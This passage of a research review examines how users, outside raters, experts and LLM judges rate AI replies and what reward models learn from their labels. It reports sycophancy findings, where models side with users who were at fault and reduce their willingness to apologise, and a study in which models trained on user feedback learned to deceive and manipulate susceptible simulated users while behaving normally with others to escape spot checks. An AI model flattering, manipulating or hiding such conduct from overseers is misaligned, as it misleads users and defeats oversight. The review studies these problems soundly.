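It is also unsurprising that the workers liked the three sets of replies equally. Even if they had noticed every endorsement of the poster's explanation and taken a full point off for it, a 13-percentage-point difference in how often it occurred would have lowered the friend persona's average rating by only 0.13, and the study treated any difference under 0.5 as equivalent. The gap may have been larger in the replies the workers saw, but it would have had to be several times larger to reach that threshold.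 Similar average ratings for the three personas are therefore weak evidence that people can't see endorsement.

Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 8,930 replies, and the two experts checked 60 of them, less than 1%. The grouping of the nine behaviours also came from a statistical analysis of the judges' scores. The judges agreed well with the experts on the 60 replies, so the comparison of personas is probably sound. But as Chi and colleagues admit, a language model judging another model's writing could overlook the same things that model did. They also did not measure effects on the people who had posted, so the danger of endorsement is plausible but not demonstrated.

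### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured effects on people. They first tested how often 11 models sided with the user. For an outside judgment, they used r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models defended the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

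The human figure for these posts is 0% because the researchers selected them that way. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models endorsed them much more often. The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, seems to be in percentage points, since it matches the average gap across the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47).

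The researchers then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined that they had posted one of four disputes in which the forum had sided against the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the first and last experiments below, and the journal version added the middle one. The table gives the effect of the approving reply relative to the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

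| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, with author of reply varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. People therefore gave higher marks to the replies that made them less likely to apologise, in disputes where outsiders thought they should. They didn't seem to realise that the assistant was taking their side, since they found the flattering and unflattering assistants equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*.

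People who only imagined themselves in the dispute preferred the approving reply at least as much as people discussing their own conflict. Companies often ask outside raters to put themselves in the user's place, as Chu and colleagues did with their annotators. Raters who do this well may also take on the user's weakness for flattery.

In the middle experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had. The replies were the same, but participants who thought a person had written them rated their quality 0.64 points higher. The approving replies swayed both groups about equally, so, as with the advertised models, the label changed the ratings but had little effect on the measured result.

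The experiments have two important limits. They included no neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so it's unclear whether approval made people more stubborn, disapproval made them more contrite, or both. In the live chats, no outsider had judged the participants' conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the flattering assistant gave the better advice. The change in people's beliefs is well established, but it counts as an error only if you accept the forum's verdicts, and forum members had heard only one side.

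In one experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which they would most want to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared users' opinions of more and less flattering assistants with their results on tasks, and likewise concludes that a positive rating may not mean the assistant was helpful or reliable. OpenAI learned this at a much larger scale when it had to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

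### What outsiders miss

These experiments checked users' ratings against results, and outsiders' ratings would sometimes fail a similar check. In the search experiments, people judging their own queries picked the better list of results slightly more often than outsiders did. In the summarising task, outsiders' ratings for consistency favoured the model whose summaries users had to edit the most.

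The quiz run by Lee and colleagues is a clearer case because its questions have right answers. The researchers put the questions to the models directly, as an outside tester would, and compared the scores with those of people using the same models. On nutrition, TextBabbage did worst alone, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best score. On US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo worst, yet Jumbo's users beat Davinci's. People may have used the models to find relevant facts and worked out the answer themselves. These reversals were a minority, and each subject had only six questions, so chance could have produced some of them. Still, an answer's usefulness depends on what the user does with it as well as on whether it is correct.

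Outside raters also can't tell whether a sympathetic reply was justified. Chi and colleagues note that agreeing with someone's moral judgment may be right when others have treated them unfairly. Clinically trained raters can recognise agreement, but like the Reddit voters in the flattery experiments, they have only the poster's account of events. The poster knows more about what happened but also has the strongest reason to see it in their own favour.

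Feeling understood has value in itself. A lonely person who wants company from a chatbot can judge better than anyone else whether they got it. If they chose a flattering assistant for that reason, they were right about their own feelings, even if the assistant later harms their friendships.

Users are less reliable at explaining why they like something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people said they wanted an AI to draft urgent emails, but their choices depended more on how much effort the email would take. A developer who relied on their explanations would offer help at the wrong times. Observing what users choose is therefore safer than asking them to explain it.

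### Which rater to trust for which question

Someone who has just finished a chat knows whether the reply addressed what they meant and was pleasant to read, but usually doesn't know yet whether its facts were right or its advice will work. Their rating of accuracy and usefulness is therefore a prediction, which fluency, advertising and flattery can all distort. The Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that users judge consequences better once they have seen them, so a company would learn more by asking again a week later. Even then, a user can't compare the outcome with what a different answer would have led to. Cheng and colleagues could make that comparison because they assigned the replies at random.

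Expert raters are better at judging facts, given time to check them, and at recognising patterns that take training to see. Expertise helps less with questions of judgment. The clinically trained raters agreed well on whether a reply soothed but only moderately on whether it endorsed too much. An LLM judge can extend the experts' work to thousands of replies, provided people check it on each kind of material. GPT-5's scores for the advertised models correlated with human raters' at 0.48 when the work came from Claude models, but at 0.18, which wasn't significant, when it came from GPT models. A developer who had checked the judge only on Claude's work would have overestimated how well it agreed with human raters on GPT's.

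When a task has a measurable result, that result should count for more than any rating. Many requests have no such result. For example, no test can show whether someone was right to stay angry with a sister, and outsiders who say the person should apologise are relying partly on their own values. If the user prefers one answer and thoughtful outsiders prefer another, more ratings won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide how far to give people what they like.

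| Who judges | Questions they can settle | Questions they can't |
|---|---|---|
| User, straight after the answer | Whether it addressed what they meant; whether they liked it, if they don't know which model wrote it | Whether it was correct; how much it really helped |
| User, after acting on it | Whether it met their need in practice | Whether another answer would have worked better |
| Ordinary outside rater | Whether it followed the visible instructions; which of two very different models is better on average | What this user meant or already knew |
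| Expert rater | Whether checkable facts are right; whether a known harmful pattern is present | Whether the user's own account is accurate; matters of taste |
| LLM judge | The same questions as the people who checked it, on the kind of material they checked | Anything those people couldn't settle |
| Nobody: measure the result | Whether people did the task better, or acted differently, with one assistant than with another | Whether they enjoyed it; whether a change in their behaviour was for the better |

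## What a reward model learns from outside ratings

When developers train a reward model on outside ratings, the assistant can learn the raters' misjudgments. A reward model scores a response without information about who sent the prompt or who labelled the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, gives an example from PRISM in which a participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred the second answer. Nearly anyone would have made the same choice, so an outside rater's label would have been just as useful. But when people who send the same prompt want different things, one score can't suit them all, and the reward model learns something like the average judgment of whoever supplied the labels.

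### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 100 people send the same prompt, and 60 want a long answer and 40 a short one. An assistant that doesn't know who is asking does best by always writing the long answer, which satisfies 60 people. A reward model trained on these people's own careful labels would score the long answer higher, because 60% of the labels favour it.

Now suppose a random 20% of the labels are wrong, the error rate implied by the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Of the 60 people who want a long answer, 48 choose it, and 8 of the other 40 choose it by mistake, so 56% of the labels favour the long answer. Its lead is smaller, but it still correctly ranks first. Now suppose instead that outside raters supply the labels and favour the long answer only 30% of the time, perhaps because they read hundreds of answers a day and value brevity.

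| Who labels | Labels for the long answer | Long answer's lead in score | What the assistant learns to write | People satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who make no mistakes | 60% | +0.41 | Long answers | 60 |
| Users who make random mistakes | 56% | +0.24 | Long answers | 60 |
| Outside raters | 30% | −0.85 | Short answers | 40 |

Collecting more labels makes up for the random mistakes. A developer needs about 90 careful labels before the 95% confidence interval for the long answer's share excludes 50%, and about 260 if a fifth of the labels are wrong. With the outside raters, about 20 labels are enough to make the developer equally confident that the short answer is better, and collecting more increases confidence in that wrong conclusion.

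Mixing the two kinds of label helps only if the outsiders' share is low enough. If the users make random mistakes as above, the order reverses once outsiders supply more than about 23% of the labels (0.56 − 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.50).

The harm also doesn't grow steadily with disagreement. A random user and a random outsider in this example would agree 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). If the outsiders favoured the long answer 51% of the time instead of 30%, agreement would rise only to about 50%, but the assistant would write long answers and satisfy 60 people. A developer therefore can't tell from an agreement rate whether outside labels will produce the wrong behaviour, and the direction of the disagreement matters more.

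The example counts people as satisfied if they get the length they wanted. If the long answer contained an error that the users missed, the outsiders' labels could be the better guide. Developers also rarely have hundreds of labels for one prompt. A reward model generalises from similar prompts, so the outsiders' preference for brevity would carry over to unlabelled prompts.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

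*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, including the labeller's identity, facts only they know, the standard they applied and their passing mistakes. The paper proves that standard training combines these differences by a voting rule called the Borda count.

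A response's Borda count is the average chance that a random labeller prefers it to each of the other possible responses. The theorem states that a reward model scores one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. This is because fitting the Bradley-Terry model adjusts the scores until each response's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of responses, and a model that can give any response any score, with a small penalty on large scores. Real training only approximates these conditions, so in practice reward models only tend to rank responses this way.

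The Borda count picks the majority's favourite when there are two responses, but with three or more it can pick a different one, even if every label is a user's own and free of mistakes. Suppose the developer adds a second short answer to the example above, and everyone thinks it slightly worse than the first short answer. The table gives the share of the 100 people who would choose the response in each row over the one in each column.

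| | Long answer | First short answer | Second short answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| First short answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Second short answer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The first short answer gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 people prefer the long one, because beating its inferior copy adds to its score. The result therefore depends on which responses the developer happened to include. Training the assistant directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of doing this, also ranks responses by Borda count when there is enough data.

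Users' own labels therefore don't guarantee a sensible average. Outside labels add a second problem, because the theorem applies to whoever did the labelling. A reward model trained on outsiders' labels learns their Borda count, which reflects users' preferences only as far as the two groups agree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a reward model still ranks responses by their average value if hidden context only adds a random amount to each response's value, drawn independently and from the same distribution for every response. Ordinary inconsistency roughly fits this condition, but an outside rater's dislike of long answers doesn't, because it lowers the value of long answers every time.

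The Borda count also ignores much of how strongly people feel. In an example in the paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information lowers the chatbot's usefulness by one point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels go against including the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

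More data doesn't fix this, because a comparison records which response someone preferred but not by how much. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average value of each response from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. Discounting weak preferences isn't always right, though, and the paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, reports a related finding for DPO. When groups of people differ systematically, two-way choices can mix their preferences so that they can't be separated without richer feedback, such as a third option.

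### Mixing labels that follow different standards

Combining user and outside labels mixes two standards of judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar mixture with a public Anthropic dataset, in which raters had picked the more helpful response in some pairs and the more harmless one in others. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs, and one on both. They then took prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

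| Labels used for training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lost some accuracy on helpfulness and still favoured a quarter of the harmful responses. Its input did not show which standard each label followed, so it could not apply one standard to dangerous requests and the other to everything else. Users and outside raters probably conflict less sharply than these two sets of instructions, which called for opposite judgments on the test prompts.

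To address this, the researchers train a model that gives each response a range of possible scores. A wide range indicates that labellers judged the response in conflicting ways. The prompt and response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with the mixture. The method detected the conflict without any record of which label followed which standard. In one version of the model, judging responses by the low end of their range reduced the share of cases in which the harmful response scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

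A developer could use the same method to find responses that users and outside raters disagree about, even in old data that doesn't identify the labellers, but it wouldn't show which group was right. Using the cautious end of the range would also lower the score of any response that people disagree about, including the Pell Grant advice that a minority needs.

### Reward models tested on users' choices

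Researchers can test a reward model by checking whether it scores the response a user chose above another response. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for 200 people in Community Alignment. A public reward model, Skywork-Reward, matched 64% of their choices. Refitting its scoring to these people's other choices raised accuracy to about 67%.

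*PEBS* (2026) reports a similar figure for PRISM. A reward model trained on 1,113 participants' choices matched 64% of the choices of 278 other participants. A much smaller model scored about three percentage points lower.

How good these figures are depends on the noise ceiling, which is unknown for both datasets. If the ceiling is 80%, as the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested for a different set of pairs, then by the formula in the first section, a model that matches 64% of choices picks the response the user truly prefers about 73% of the time. If the ceiling is 70%, the same model does so about 85% of the time.

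Eldagla and colleagues also tested how much preferences depend on who is choosing. Their method combines preferences shared by everyone with an adjustment for each person, learned from a median of about 225 pairs per person. The adjustment did not change accuracy on new pairs, even for the people with the most data. For people who were not in the training data, an adjustment learned from five pairs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. An older personalisation method did worse than the unmodified reward model because it memorised its training data (99.5% accuracy on pairs it had trained on and 61% on new ones).

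To check that their method could detect personal tastes, the researchers tried it on 60 invented people with conflicting preferences. A single shared set of preferences matched 52% of the choices, while each person's own set matched 91%. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found a large group of people who always wanted short answers, like the 40 in the worked example, since length is easy to detect. People may instead want short answers to some prompts and long answers to others.

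The result is surprising because a language model had written the Community Alignment responses specifically to represent different values. The researchers kept only English data, which may have removed much of the variation between countries. They also point out that their method could have missed weaker tastes or tastes it can't represent.

### Contested pairs and users' stated needs

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, looked for pairs of responses on which personal taste should matter most. They took the choices of 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants and kept only people with at least five comparisons, prompts that GPT-4o-mini thought suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B different kinds of information and asked it to predict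 the user's choice.

| What the judge was given besides the prompt and responses | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| The person's demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| A description of the person, written by a language model from their earlier choices | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples of the person's earlier choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The low figures come partly from how the researchers chose the pairs. If five judges split three to two, they can't average more than 60% on that pair, so a similar judge was bound to do badly. Users are probably also less consistent on contested pairs, which lowers the best accuracy any judge could reach. The researchers removed PRISM pairs whose scores differed by less than 10 points out of 100, but about a fifth of the repeated scores in PRISM differed by 15 points or more, so users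 could easily have made some of the remaining choices differently.

Examples of a person's choices helped this judge more than a description did, as they did when Claude predicted individual annotators' labels in *PERSONAJUDGE*. The gain on Arena is uncertain because the margin of error is about four points either way. The pattern differed for smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 61.6% on Arena with both a description and examples, and 53.7% with neither.

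In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept users' inconsistency out of the test by not using their choices. The 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, which *P-GenRM* (2026) describes as a collection from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange with criteria tailored to each person who asked. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one response that met the person's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Five annotators who could see the criteria scored the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on average for meeting the person's needs, and the second kind about 1.5.

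The reward models had only the question and the responses. The best, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Models that give each response a single score, the kind developers usually train on comparisons, were right between 49% and 75% of the time. The noise ceiling should be close to 100%, because the criteria determine which response is right and annotators who knew them found the difference obvious. Most of the best model's errors must therefore come from missing information or poor judgment. An outside rater who labels pairs without knowing what the person needed would probably make many of the same errors.

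The comparison has weaknesses. Ma and colleagues describe the two kinds of response as equally good in general, but the ones that ignored the person's needs scored 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness and the others 4.9 to 5.0. Some of the accuracy probably reflects that gap, and Gemini may have had an advantage in judging its own writing. The two kinds of response also differ more than two ordinary responses would, because one kind was written to avoid every criterion, so a real outside rater's task would usually be harder. Giving standard reward models the person's earlier questions made them less accurate, which the researchers attribute to training that included only prompts and responses.

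### Refusals that people prefer and reward models mark down

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared reward models' scores with people's reactions to refusals. They gave 480 people in the United States a query and a motive for sending it. For example, someone might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. Each participant rated eight responses, 3,840 in all. GPT-4o had written the responses in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that suggested another topic, an answer with only general information, and a full answer.

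Participants liked the full answer best and the vague answer, which the researchers call partial compliance, second best. The vague answer lowered ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants' assigned motives had almost no effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the response matched what participants had expected.

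The researchers then scored the five styles with five public reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often got the lowest score of the four ways of holding back, and several models scored a flat refusal highest when the motive was malicious. The researchers suggest that this is partly why assistants rarely use partial compliance. On 440 queries that sounded harmful, however, two of the reward models scored the full answer highest even when the motive was malicious, while others ranked it lower.

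This comparison of users with a reward model trained on outside ratings is imperfect because the participants had not written the queries and had no real need for the answers. They were outside raters imagining themselves as users, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in the role. The paper's account of partial compliance is also hard to interpret. It describes partial compliance as often the least favoured of the refusals under all conditions, but also reports that the models moved away from it when the motive changed from innocent to malicious, which suggests that it had scored well when the motive was innocent.

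The participants' preferences aren't necessarily what a developer should train for, since participants also liked full answers to malicious requests. The researchers define partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, so some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice what was missing. Someone who needed the information would notice when they tried to use it. The low scores alone therefore don't show that the reward models were wrong, though a flat refusal is a poor response to someone with an innocent reason for asking.

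### Training on users' own labels

The obvious alternative is to collect labels from the people who write the prompts. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The developer can't pay these users or check their work in the usual ways, and some of them will click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate which users are paying attention. The two responses come from different models, one known to be stronger. If the stronger model gives the better response to a share μ of prompts, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, will choose it with probability

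½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model 74% of the time, or about 37 times in 50. A user who clicks at random will choose it about 25 times in 50. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts and discards the labels of the least attentive, without needing to analyse the prompts or responses.

The researchers tested it on 400 simulated users who each labelled 50 pairs. A reward model supplied the label when a user was attentive, and otherwise the label was random. The researchers then trained one assistant on all the labels and another on the labels of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often each assistant's responses beat the original model's.

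| Prompts | Distribution of attentiveness | All labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types of user, one mostly casual | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | A continuous spread | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types of user, one mostly casual | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | A continuous spread | 67% | 68% |

When both responses came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users both choose each side about half the time. The method therefore requires a developer to show many users a response that the developer expects to be worse.

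The simulation can't test what happens when attentive users want different things, because one reward model supplied all the attentive choices. The analysis assumes that every user would, if attentive, prefer the stronger model equally often, and the researchers suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate that rate from a few dozen examples. The outside raters' preferences would then determine which users count as attentive. If experts in the worked example considered the short answers better and the stronger model wrote them, the 60 people who want long answers would keep choosing the weaker model, and the method would treat them as careless and discard their labels. The reward model would then learn only from the other 40 people. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kind of prompts they send, which would help if tastes differed between groups but not within them.

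Users' labels can also teach a reward model crude rules. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM participants, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five, so they could compare the model's predictions for that pair with and without training on it.

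On new pairs, the models relied heavily on length and on whether the response did what the user had asked. They could predict that someone had preferred a short reply or a refusal mainly when that pair had been in the training data. In PRISM, the models also learned to recognise the styles of the 21 assistants and favoured the ones that participants usually liked. In Community Alignment, they learned traits of participants from a second wave, which the researchers had recruited to include more people with less education. Neither pattern would help with new assistants and new users.

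These problems come from pooling many people's labels, so users' labels would have them too. If most users prefer the longer response on most prompts, a model that learns "longer is better" will predict well on average but fail on the prompts where users wanted a short one. Flattery had little overall effect on the models' predictions in this study. Paid participants who judge a few replies may have less reason to reward flattery than people seeking approval for a real decision.

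Flattery is still a serious risk when a developer optimises directly for approval. The best-known case is OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and the overall approval rate would barely change. The simulated users were language models, so the experiments show what this kind of training can produce but not how often real users would reward manipulation.

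### The missing experiment

No published study up to October 2026 appears to have trained two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one with the prompt writers' labels and the other with outsiders'. The existing datasets aren't enough to do this. PRISM has only the users' labels, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have mostly outsiders'. The relabelled Arena battles have both, but each study relabelled only a few hundred pairs, while the reward models trained on PRISM used tens of thousands.

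The nearest evidence comes from Eldagla and colleagues, who found a three-point gain when they refitted a public reward model to people's choices in Community Alignment. The gain probably overstates the benefit of users' labels, because the new training data also resembled the test data in its subjects and in the model that wrote the responses. Some of the choices were probably outside ratings too, since Community Alignment includes prompts that researchers supplied.

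A matched experiment would need to test more than how well each reward model predicts users' choices. The model trained on users' labels would probably do better on that test, even if it had learned to favour the errors and flattery that users overlook. For a second test, researchers could train an assistant with each reward model, then either have experts check its facts or measure how well people complete tasks with it.
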